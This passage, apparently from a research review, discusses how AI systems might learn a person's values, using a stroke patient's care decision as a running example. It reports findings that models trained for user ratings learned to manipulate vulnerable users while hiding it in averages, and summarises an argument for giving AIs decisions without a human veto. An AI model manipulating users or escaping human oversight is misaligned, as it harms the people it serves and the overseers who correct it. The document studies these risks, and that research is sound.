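People's judgments also change in moral dilemmas that don't involve kidney allocation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, somebody could save five people by causing the death of one. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. Such changes limit how well any method can predict a person's answers, which is why Park and colleagues compared their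 simulations' accuracy with people's own consistency.

### Separating change from noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. The fictional patients now differed in up to eight ways. Answers to the six repeated pairs changed between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. To avoid the circularity in the earlier study, the researchers used only the other pairs to estimate how close each decision was. Closer decisions were still less stable.

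To separate change from noise, the researchers compared two kinds of stability. Response stability is how often someone gives the same answer to a repeated pair. Model stability is how well the models fitted to different sessions agree, after correcting for chance agreement. In principle, noise should alter individual answers but barely affect the fitted model, while a change in how someone decides should alter the model. They split people at the median on both measures.

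| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Came to rely on fewer facts about the patients |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | The same, but began by using more facts |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many facts, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many facts, but changed their weights a lot |

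The separation is far from clean. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will itself be unstable, which may be why most people fell into the first or last group. The evidence that the last group's weights kept changing is also weaker than it looks, because the measure adds up the changes between successive sessions. That total can only rise, and random errors in the fitted weights would also raise it.

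How prediction accuracy changes over time is better evidence. The researchers trained a model on one of a person's sessions and tested it on the later ones. If people's answers were equally noisy throughout, the model's error rate would stay constant. In three of four tests, the error rate for the last group increased with the number of questions since training, and the fourth test narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase was smaller in the other groups. In a separate test on held-out answers, models of people in the last group were wrong 16 percentage points more often than models of people in the first.

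Something seems to have changed within two weeks for at least some people, but not necessarily their values. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, even over many sessions, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

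### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of reporting one they already had. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in 1971. People choose between two bets and separately state a price for each. One bet might offer a 90% chance of winning $10 and the other a 10% chance of winning $90. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Most reversals in the experiments went in this direction. Random error can also cause reversals, but if it were equally large in both tasks, it should cause them about equally often in each direction. A common explanation for the pattern is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize.

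Something similar could happen with the stroke patient. If she is offered three years at home or six in care, she might choose home, which puts q below 0.5. If she is asked how many years at home would be as good as six in care, she might focus mainly on the number of years and say four, which makes q 0.67. She might give these same two answers every time, so her response stability would be perfect, but the estimate of q would still depend on which question the interviewer asked.

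Repeating a question in the same format can't detect this problem. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts but always asked for a choice between two patients, so their figures don't show how people would have answered in another format. An interviewer would have to ask about the same trade-off in different formats. If the answers all put q between 0.45 and 0.67, the disagreement wouldn't affect the patient's real decision, because care is better than home throughout that range. If they ranged from 0.3 to 0.67, asking more questions in either format wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

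Some preferences are less flexible. People's choices on the easy kidney pairs were almost perfectly stable, which suggests that they started with some firm priorities, and Keswani and colleagues point out that preferences may become more settled as people make more choices. An AI could therefore keep asking until a preference settles, though its questions might partly shape the result, and different questions might have led to a different one. Stability also doesn't prove that a preference reflects a value, since a lifelong fear would produce the same answer every time.

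### Broad values over many years

If answers to specific questions are unstable, an AI might do better to learn someone's broad values, such as how much she cares about security or independence. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and surveyed them seven times on nine such values. People's scores on the same value had an average correlation of 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first and the last.

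The small difference between the two correlations is encouraging, even though both look low. If the surveys had measured people's values exactly and those values had drifted at a steady rate, six consecutive correlations of 0.53 would have multiplied to about 0.02 over the twelve years. The actual correlation was 0.44, so most of the disagreement between surveys was probably measurement error or short-lived fluctuation. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 roughly estimates the stability of the underlying values at 0.83, although this counts any real change between consecutive surveys as error.

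Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.61 but varied widely, and for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. Younger adults changed most, with an average of 0.48 for millennials and 0.64 for baby boomers. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports, from two long-running German surveys, that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. Answers given years ago are therefore a safer guide to the values of an older patient than to those of a thirty-year-old, as long as nothing has happened to change the older patient's priorities.

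Serious illness may change people's values. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences for care at least once. Some of these changes may have been noise rather than new values, and noise has more chances to appear when patients are measured more often. If a patient whose values never changed gave the less typical of two answers 10% of the time, she would appear to change in 18% of studies with two measurements and 52% of studies with seven. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional measurement.

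But some of the changes followed events in patients' lives. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to move towards preferring quality of life over length of life. Murali and colleagues also mention a study in which terminally ill patients reported their will to live every twelve hours. It rose and fell with their health and mood, so an interviewer who asked only once could mistake a temporary feeling for a lasting value.

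Some priorities are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they gave to remaining independent was stable for 86% of them, but the importance of extending life was stable for only 61%. The stroke patient's decision depends on both, so the number of years she would give up to run her own life may have changed even if her wish to do so hasn't.

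### From broad values to particular decisions

Broad values also predict behaviour poorly. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reviewed studies that linked general moral values to specific actions. The significant correlations were no higher than 0.2 to 0.3, so the values explained at most 4 to 9% of the variation in behaviour. Suppose half of people would take some action, and a value correlates with that action at 0.3. Knowing whether someone was in the upper or lower half on that value would raise the accuracy of a guess from 50% to about 60%.

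Before a value affects what someone does, they have to notice that it is at stake, weigh it against their other values, form an intention and carry it out. Van den Berg and colleagues give the example of a civil servant who puts fairness before loyalty. He would refuse to issue a friend's permit without the proper procedure, but if the friend and a stranger were drowning, he wouldn't toss a coin to decide which to save.

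Values that people state about a specific context predict behavior somewhat better. In the researchers' own surveys, values about animal welfare predicted meat eating better than general moral values did. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with VISTA, which assumes that a person's priorities hold across situations. They say it is an open question whether VISTA would work on concrete dilemmas.

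An AI therefore can't avoid unstable answers by asking about more general values. Murali and colleagues found no sign that patients' broad goals for their care were more stable than their preferences about particular treatments. For the stroke patient, the most useful record would probably be her answers about living at home and in care, given on several occasions and with her reasons. Her score for independence on a general questionnaire would mainly help fill gaps in that record.

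### Whether the persona stays the same

Persona matching also needs the model to be stable. A utility function always gives the same result for the same input, but a language model's persona can change during a conversation.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven language models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. They tested the models at ten points in conversations of more than 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, the models' knowledge of their characters, speaking style and scores on a personality questionnaire all became less accurate, and their personalities came to resemble those of the same models with no assigned character. The conversations were well within the amount of text the models could process, so the decline wasn't due to the instructions dropping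 out.

Fidelity fell faster when users asked for help with ordinary tasks than when they asked the characters about themselves. This matters because a hospital would mostly use the patient's persona for practical questions. Because the drift is towards the model's default, the errors wouldn't cancel out. A persona that at first refused the care home for the patient's reasons could end up recommending whatever the ordinary Assistant would.

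The default Assistant persona can also drift, even in a fairly short conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects. Three models stayed close to the Assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

It is hard to say how quickly a patient's persona would drift in practice. Few real conversations last 100 rounds. A 2024 experiment found significant drift within eight rounds, but as *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes, it used LLaMA-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, talking to itself. Most of these studies also used fictional characters or the Assistant. A real person's persona is less vivid and might fade sooner.

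One suspected cause of drift, described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that instructions at the start of a conversation lose influence as more text follows them. If so, the simplest remedy is to ask the persona each important question in a new conversation. Training the persona into the model may also help. *Point of Order* (2025) tested how easily a turn could be attributed to the right speaker early and late in simulated public meetings. The average change was 0.080 for trained personas and 0.128 for personas that relied on prompts alone, but training reduced the drift in only 12 of 18 comparisons. A steering vector might last better than a prompt because the developer adds it at every step, but Xu and colleagues tested theirs on separate questions, not in long conversations.

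Updating the language model creates another problem. The part of VISTA that turns a person's profile into a steering vector works with only one language model, so developers would have to retrain it for each new one. The profile and the system for choosing questions don't depend on the language model and could be reused. A written description or a transcript can also be moved to a new model, but the new model may interpret it differently. Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations were about as accurate with a much newer model, but two models with the same overall accuracy can still make different predictions about a particular person. A hospital would therefore need to test a patient's persona again after every update.

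### Models that let values move

A developer who expects someone's values to change can include the change in the model. The simplest way is to assume that q moves a little each year, by a random amount, and that each answer measures it with some error. Old answers then count for less:

weight of an answer = 1 / (error variance + yearly drift variance × age of the answer in years)

Suppose the patient's answers implied a q of 0.20 ten years ago and 0.55 last month. A model that treats q as fixed averages them to 0.375, which makes two years at home slightly better than five in care. If the model instead lets q drift, with an error variance of 0.04 and a drift variance of 0.01 per year, the recent answer gets a weight of 25 and the old one about 7. The estimate rises to 0.47, and five years in care becomes the better option.

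The recommendation now depends on the drift variance, which an interviewer can't estimate from two answers. The interviewer could estimate it by repeating some questions on the same day and others years later. With these numbers, the squared difference between two answers would average 0.08 on the same day and 0.18 after ten years, and the excess of 0.10 would be due to drift. Few people will answer enough repeated questions, so in practice the drift rate would have to be estimated from other people's answers. That rate would be too high for someone whose values never changed and too low for someone whose life had just changed drastically.

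Keswani and colleagues describe several other approaches. Some give extra weight to the latest choices, some are designed to tolerate noisy answers, and some assume that the person is still finding out what she likes and try to predict what she will settle on. Each suits a different cause of change. Giving recent answers extra weight is right if her values have changed, but if she was just tired when she gave them, it favours her least reliable answers.

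### When the AI changes the values it is learning

In all these models, the person's values change for reasons unrelated to the AI. But an AI that asks questions and gives advice can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical framework in which the AI's actions can alter a person's reward function. The paper shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can end up rewarding an AI for changing what people want.

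For example, suppose the stroke patient's q was 0.25 before anyone advised her, and an AI could raise it to 0.75 by repeatedly praising the care home. The table gives the value of each plan, measured in years at home.

| What the AI does | Value by her original q | Value by her q afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gives neutral advice and sends her home | 2 | 2 |
| Gives neutral advice and sends her to care | 1.25 | 1.25 |
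| Praises the care home and sends her there | 1.25 | 3.75 |

An AI that maximizes value according to her later q will choose persuasion, and she will be satisfied with the result. An AI that uses her original q has no reason to persuade her. But it ignores every later change, so it would send her home even if an honest visit had led her to prefer care. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of an AI's goal when preferences can change. Each one either left room for unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful. They also found that making an AI plan over a shorter period could partly reduce its incentive to influence people.

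Later work suggests that this incentive can affect real language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. This happened even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, and the models behaved normally with the rest, so the manipulation could easily be hidden in an average over all users.

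An AI could also influence people without any incentive to. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which feedback on people's kidney decisions affected their later judgments, depending on the feedback's content and source. Xu and colleagues warn that a model steered towards someone's values may reinforce the views she already has. Her answers would then become more stable, and a developer could take this as a sign that the estimate of her values was good.

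It is less clear whether questions alone change what patients want. Among the better studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, the share of patients who changed their preferences was about 20 percentage points higher in studies that held discussions about future care between measurements. That estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no effect, and four randomised trials found no significant difference. Such discussions are meant to make people think, so some change might be welcome.

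A model that allows a person's values to change over time does not protect them from the AI's influence. It would follow the patient's q from 0.25 to 0.75 and predict her new choices correctly, but the hospital couldn't tell from it whether she had reconsidered or the AI had worn her down. To find out, the hospital would need her answers from before the AI gave any advice, a record of everything the AI told her, and ideally the answers of similar patients who had received only neutral information.

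## Present choices or considered judgment as the thing to match

If the hospital had a persona that made every choice the stroke patient would have made, it would also repeat her mistakes. Suppose she always refused care homes because she believed that residents had to share bedrooms, when nearly all residents have their own. An AI that matched her choices would send her home, while one that aimed at her considered judgment might choose the care home.

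Matching a person's actual choices has two advantages. Those choices are on record, so other people can check the AI's answer against them, whereas nobody has observed what she would choose if she were better informed. Also, an AI allowed to correct her could overrule her whenever it disagreed and call the result her considered judgment. But few people would want an AI to repeat a mistake that they would have corrected once they knew the facts.

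### The ideal adviser

In an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, crazy88 and a co-author explain why some philosophers define a person's good as what an idealised version of that person would advise. Suppose someone wants to drink from a glass that she thinks holds water but actually holds bleach. Wanting to drink it doesn't make it good for her, so perhaps her good is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. But someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, while her fully informed self would already know and wouldn't want to look. The usual solution is to ask what the informed self would want the actual, less informed person to do.

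The philosopher Connie Rosati calls these views ideal adviser theories. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in his thinking or in choosing means to his ends. An adviser who already knew how the stroke patient would take to the care home would not need a trial week there, but might still want the actual patient to have one. The definition does not require the adviser to prefer a longer life. If the patient would choose two years in her own house over five elsewhere even with vivid knowledge of both, the adviser would want her to go home.

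### Whether the adviser could speak for the person

David Sobel raised four objections in 1994, which crazy88 and a co-author summarise. One is that there would be too many advisers, because a person's outlook changes over time. The fully informed patient at sixty might give different advice from the same patient at eighty. Choosing one adviser looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for settling disagreements.

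Two more objections concern how the adviser would become informed. Sobel argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Forty years in her own house, for example, would affect how the patient experienced a care home. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that anyone who suddenly remembered so many lives could judge each one fairly, and he thinks the experience might drive the adviser mad. One could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but an adviser who could survive this might be too unlike the patient to speak for her.

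Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser who knew how good life could be might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. This worry is serious for the stroke patient, because an adviser who vividly remembered perfect health might judge life after the stroke by what she had lost. The adviser might then see little value in either two years or five, even if the patient would find that life well worth living.

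Rosati questions the adviser's authority. Learning so much would change someone's character, and the patient could reasonably ask why she should care what the changed woman wants for her. The problem gets worse as the idealisation goes further. Correcting a belief about bedrooms doesn't raise it, because the patient would recognise the corrected judgment as her own.

### Extrapolating one person's volition

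Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, proposed something similar in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. He called it coherent extrapolated volition, meaning roughly what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The one-person version doesn't have to combine different people's wishes.

A comment on the essay by crazy88 and the co-author describes how an AI might begin. It builds a model that predicts the person's decisions, separates what she values from what she believes, replaces her beliefs with more accurate ones, and runs the model again. Suppose that a year in care is worth 0.6 of a year at home to the patient if she has her own room and 0.2 if she shares. She thinks there is a 90% chance of sharing, but the real chance is 10%. The value of a year in care, q, is then

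with her beliefs: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

with accurate beliefs: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

Five years in care are worth 1.2 years at home given her beliefs and 2.8 given the facts, so the extrapolated choice is the care home, although her values haven't changed. But her choices show only that she treats a year in care as worth 0.24 of a year at home. To replace her belief, the AI has to learn from another source that she expected to share. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, choices alone can't separate values from errors.

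crazy88 and the co-author reply to Sobel that an extrapolation has a more modest job than a theory of value. Railton was defining what is good for a person, so his account has to give a plausible answer in every case. An AI only needs a reasonably accurate way to find out what someone values.

The essay also suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates several versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade. This gives a rule for settling disagreements without anyone having to live every life and forget it. The essay concedes that this may not remove the fear of an adviser who thinks the person would be better off dead.

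The choice of rule still matters. Suppose the patient's parliament has three members. One spent a month in a care home and has a q of 0.7, while the other two spent the month at home with nurses and have q values of 0.3 and 0.35. A majority vote sends her home, because two of the three put q below 0.4. Averaging gives a q of 0.45, which favours the care home, but it assumes that a year at home is worth the same to all three. Trading doesn't help much, because with only one decision, the member who favours care has little to offer the others. Somebody also has to decide who sits in the parliament, since adding another member who had spent a month in care could tie the vote.

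Oleg Trott, in *Alignment*, suggests the simpler approach of telling a very capable language model to do what a particular person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted. One commenter recognised this as a one-person version of Yudkowsky's idea, and another collected objections to it. A person's mood when she hears an argument can affect whether she trusts it, so small accidents could lead her to different conclusions. Different experiences can also give her different values, and there is no standard way to make her more intelligent or better informed.

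One commenter in the same discussion agrees that there is no single right answer, but points out that an AI could pick any of the many outcomes people would love. That may be enough for humanity's future, but it doesn't help the patient if half of her possible reflections lead her to choose the care home and half lead her to choose her own home. A more useful reply is that a limited extrapolation may be fairly stable even if an unlimited one is not. Its example of a limited one is someone twice as intelligent, thinking for ten times as long with ten times as much information. An AI could be more cautious still, correcting only factual mistakes and adding only experiences the patient could really have had, such as the trial week.

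### Asking which choices someone would take back

In preference elicitation, the person can do the reflecting herself. After a series of questions, the interviewer shows her her answers, points out where they seem to conflict, gives her any facts she lacked, and asks which choices she would take back. This resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes as repeatedly revising one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they no longer conflict. For example, if she holds that she must never be a burden but keeps choosing to live near her daughter, she may decide that the principle was too strict.

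The interviewer also has to ask why the patient takes back a choice. Suppose that before her stroke she chose three years at home over six in care, and four years at home over ten in care. If q has the same three possible values as before, all equally likely at the start, and b is 1, the average q after both answers is 0.30. She then takes back the second answer.

| Reason for taking the answer back | What the interviewer should do | Average q | Better option now |
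|---|---|---|---|
| She misread the question and isn't sure what she would say | Delete the answer | 0.39 | Home, by about eleven days |
| She misread the question and would have chosen care | Reverse the answer | 0.51 | Care |
| She had thought that residents share bedrooms | Ask both questions again | Unknown | Unknown |

In the last case, the mistaken belief probably affected the first answer too, even though she didn't take it back.

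She may also take answers back to please the interviewer, especially if it questions only the answers it disagrees with. The interviewer should therefore question some of the choices that point towards care as well as some that point towards home, and ask how she would defend each. This only works while she can talk. After the stroke, an AI would have to infer which choices she would have taken back.

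### Letting a persona reflect

A developer could try this with a matched persona by giving it the facts about bedrooms and the best arguments on both sides, letting it reason for as long as necessary, and asking what it now prefers. Unlike the patient, the persona can do this after her stroke, and can repeat it a hundred times to check whether it always reaches the same conclusion.

The difficulty is that the developer matched the persona to her choices, and those may contain no information about how she changes her mind. *Belief Engine* (2026) argues that the specification of a simulated persona should include how it treats new information as well as its role. The system represents a belief by its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and has an uptake setting, u, for how readily the agent takes up new arguments. A simplified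 version for the patient's choice would be

log-odds of choosing home = log-odds before the argument - u × strength of the argument

Suppose that two personas both choose home with probability 0.68 (log-odds 0.75) and both match every choice she has made. They then hear an argument of strength 1.5 for the care home. A stubborn persona with a u of 0.2 still chooses home 61% of the time, while an open-minded one with a u of 1 chooses it 32% of the time. No record of choices she made before hearing the argument could show which persona is more like her. Real people are more complicated, since someone may trust her doctor but ignore her daughter, or accept arguments about money but not about religion.

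The language model has to supply any part of the persona's reasoning that the patient's record leaves out. A commenter on *Alignment* makes this point about models trained only to predict text. When such a model is asked what someone would want after careful thought, it writes what would probably follow that request on the internet. Stories about people who reflect on a decision often end in a change of heart, so a persona might change its mind to follow that pattern. A chatbot has had further training, but it may reason as its default Assistant would rather than as the patient would.

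To test whether a persona reflects like a person, researchers would need people's answers from before and after they received new information. They could fit each persona only to the person's earlier answers, give it the same information, and compare its new answer with the person's. Comparing only the final answers would be misleading. If 20 out of 100 patients switched between home and care after a discussion, personas that never changed their answers would match 80 of the final answers. Personas that switched in 20 cases chosen at random would match only 68 on average, despite making the right number of switches. Researchers would need to check whether the personas switched for the same people, and for the reasons those people gave. They would also need a group that received no new information, because some people's answers change from day to day anyway.

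Deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens answer a question, study and discuss it, and then answer it again, produce data of roughly this kind. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests simulated discussions against a real one. It concludes that a simulation can have any one of three properties without the others: looking like deliberation, matching a population's views, and changing positions in response to other participants. Even a close match would only show that the simulated population had changed as the real one did. A hospital would need the same evidence for individuals, ideally from patients discussing their own care.

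### Advisers that hold people to their values or help them change

People who can still talk could reflect with an AI. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personalised adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser mentions her vegetarian ideals, and she replies that they aren't hers. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still hold those ideals and be making excuses.

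An adviser that sticks to a user's earlier values could hold her to ideals she has outgrown, while one that accepts whatever she says today would go along with every excuse. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem and proposes co-reasoning, in which user and adviser each have to give reasons but the adviser can never veto what the user does. The adviser might ask whether she ever believed that eating meat was wrong, what she felt when it reminded her, and what has changed. It should ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated, and leave its models unchanged if the answers are inconclusive.

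Lang suggests some clues for telling a lapse from a real change. If a person feels she has betrayed herself, that suggests a lapse, while if her old ideal now feels foreign to her, that suggests a change. Lang acknowledges that these clues can mislead, citing Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty because he believes helping him is wrong. An adviser that trusted his guilt would have urged him to turn Jim in. Asking for more explanation of sudden changes also favours a person's old values. Lang accepts a transformative experience as a good reason for a radical change, and a stroke is one, but a patient who has lost her speech can't explain how it changed her.

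The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that user and adviser would not be equals. If they disagreed about what she really values, the adviser could tell her that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and she might find that hard to resist even if the adviser was wrong. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, agrees that she would find it hard to resist and thinks she should, just as she would if thirty close friends and relatives told her the same thing. This comparison overstates the strength of the adviser's evidence, because thirty people form their opinions at least partly independently, while one model may have interpreted all 132 occasions and made the same mistake each time. Even a perfect record of her past values would be limited evidence about whether she had just changed her mind.

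Queloz also worries that companies or governments could use such advisers to manipulate people. Lang replies that a properly personalised adviser would take in information only from its user, but admits that it would be hard to verify whether a company had built one. Restricting the adviser's information wouldn't be enough, because a language model already has default values before it learns anything about the user. Queloz is also concerned that an adviser might turn political problems into personal ones. For example, if the patient dreaded care homes because the local ones were short of staff, the adviser might help her overcome her dread when she had good reason to complain. Lang thinks this depends on the user's aspirations, and that an adviser could just as well make someone more politically aware. Lang agrees with Queloz that preventing domination should come before helping people live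 up to their ideals.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI that assists someone in all areas of life over a long period should target neither her present nor her informed preferences. They call informed preferences a "partial solution", which works when a person changes her mind because she has learned something, since her later preferences are then better informed. But people also change through drift, by deliberate choice, or because they adapt to bad circumstances. If the patient's relatives had treated her as a burden for years and she had come to want very little, her new preferences would be no better informed than her old ones.

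This criticism applies to much of the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI with the standards of its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that her preferences in one situation carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It puts her values ahead of her immediate requests, lets them develop without manipulating them, and takes other people's interests into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept preference learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one thing off against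 another.

The best reply is that preferences can be a poor definition of what matters to someone and still be the best evidence of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this, since their assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. Preference elicitation and persona matching would remain useful, but they would inform the AI's decision without settling it. The ideal also gives little guidance in the stroke patient's case. A good assistant would stay neutral on a hard choice and leave it to her, but she can't make it, so the hospital has to rank home and care on her behalf. If it bases the ranking on her values, it must again decide between the values she had and the ones she would have reached.

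Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to agree on what a good assistant does, and their proposal has the advantage that people can debate such a standard openly. It would be easier to hold a hospital to a rule about when an AI may depart from the patient's recorded choices than to what she would have thought after a year of reflection, which nobody can check.

### Who should do the reflecting

Some people who work on alignment think an AI should give people the time and safety to work out what they want, rather than try to complete their reflection for them. It should keep their options open in the meantime and let them decide when and how AI takes part. For the patient, this might mean a trial month in the care home while her daughter keeps the house. Even without speech, the patient might show whether she was content there, or she might recover enough to say. But keeping options open for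 a month uses up a large share of two years, and somebody still has to decide at the end of it.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues instead for handing society's most important decisions to AIs. They could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and every past society has made terrible moral mistakes without noticing. If humans kept a veto, they would probably block the corrections they most needed, much as a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would make his play worse. The AIs would first have to meet demanding conditions, including strong evidence that they are aligned, skill in philosophy, stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and a record of good decisions when little is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current models lack stable preferences of this kind.

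These AIs would pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise a compromise between the values people would hold on reflection. Bentham's Bulldog replies to those who might dislike the result that someone about to drink poison has a reason not to drink it, because she wouldn't want to if she knew more. This is the reasoning behind the ideal adviser, so the objections of Sobel and Rosati apply here too. The argument is persuasive when a single fact would change her mind, but much less so when the AI's conclusions depend on long reflection that she might not recognise as her own.

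The chess comparison also fails for a decision like the patient's, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, but people disagree about what would be a good outcome for her. An AI with excellent moral judgment might see that the hospital should respect her attachment to her house and still not know how strong that attachment was. Bentham's Bulldog is mainly concerned with decisions that affect enormous numbers of beings whose interests people often neglect, and suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of matters close to home, which would presumably include where one woman spends her last years.

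## Testing the estimate and deciding when the AI should ask

A hospital needs to know how far it can trust an estimate of the stroke patient's values, whether it is trying to match her present choices or her considered judgment. It can test the estimate in several ways, and the harder tests catch errors the easier ones miss. Most of the tests require her answers, so the hospital would have to run them before she lost the ability to answer.

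### From held-out choices to the person's own verdict

The easiest test is to predict held-out choices. It exposes overfitting, in which a model fits the slips and accidents in someone's answers as if they were a pattern. Few people answer enough questions to set many aside, so researchers often fit the model to all the answers but one, predict the missing answer, and repeat this for each answer. The result for one person is still imprecise. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 20 choices will typically be off by about ten percentage points, so the hospital could easily confuse it with a model that is right 60% of the time. An average over hundreds of people is much more precise, but it shows only that the method works in general.

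A model can predict a patient's answers well without any information about her, because most people agree on many questions. The hospital should therefore test whether the model predicts her answers more accurately than the average person's answers do, and than a model fitted in the same way to someone else does. If either does as well, the estimate contains little that is specific to her.

This comparison is clearest on questions where the two models disagree. With only two options, exactly one model is right on each of these questions. Suppose the patient's model and the average agree on 80 of 100 questions, and of the other 20, her model is right on 14 and the average on 6. Her model's overall accuracy is only eight points higher, but it is right more than twice as often on the questions where an individual estimate makes a difference.

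A model can pass both tests and still have learned the wrong value. The persona that valued safety, for example, fitted the patient's treatment decisions as well as the one that valued independence. To expose this error, a tester has to ask about a situation in which the two values favour different choices, such as the risky operation. If the patient accepted it, the odds in favour of independence would rise by a factor of more than seven. The Deep Value Benchmark uses the same kind of question. Choices held back at random seldom include such a situation, so someone has to work out which values the model might have confused.

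A model that correctly predicts her choices in new situations may still predict choices she would regret. The best evidence of whether she would regret them is her own judgment of decisions the AI has already made. If the AI had once picked a rehabilitation clinic for her, she could have said afterwards whether it was the right choice. A complaint that nobody visited her there would also have shown that the model left out the value she places on company.

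*Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, a Cosmos Institute essay against deferring to AI, points out that her verdict is unreliable if the AI has influenced what she wants. People may also approve of almost any reasonable decision. To guard against both problems, a tester could ask the patient what she wants before showing her the AI's decision, and mix in unlabelled decisions from another patient's model. If she approved of both sets equally often, her approval would be little evidence that the estimate was right.

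### Correcting an estimate written in plain language

A person can also check the estimate itself if it is in words she can read. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a way to translate a fitted preference model into statements that people can correct. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and groups the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. It then judges which options score higher on each dimension. A program uses these judgments to find the direction that matches each dimension in an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.

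After each choice, the program shows the person what it infers about three of the dimensions. In one version she keeps or removes each inference, and in the other she can move it along a five-level scale. The program then looks for the weights that make this total smallest:

misfit to her choices + c × (size of the weights)² + m × (distance from her corrections)²

The number m sets how much her corrections count. In the keep-or-remove version, removing a statement pulls the weight towards zero, not towards its opposite. Someone who disliked company could therefore reject the statement that she liked it but couldn't record her dislike.

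Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices each. About a third only made choices, and the rest also corrected the program's inferences. The table shows the change in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
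| Keep-or-remove corrections added to the named dimensions | +4.5 | -0.7 |
| Five-level corrections added to the named dimensions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the small loss on films. Random dimensions are a weak comparison, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as ten unnamed ones chosen to capture as much of the variation between options as possible. Making the model readable therefore didn't seem to reduce its accuracy. Corrections helped most when the person had made only a few choices.

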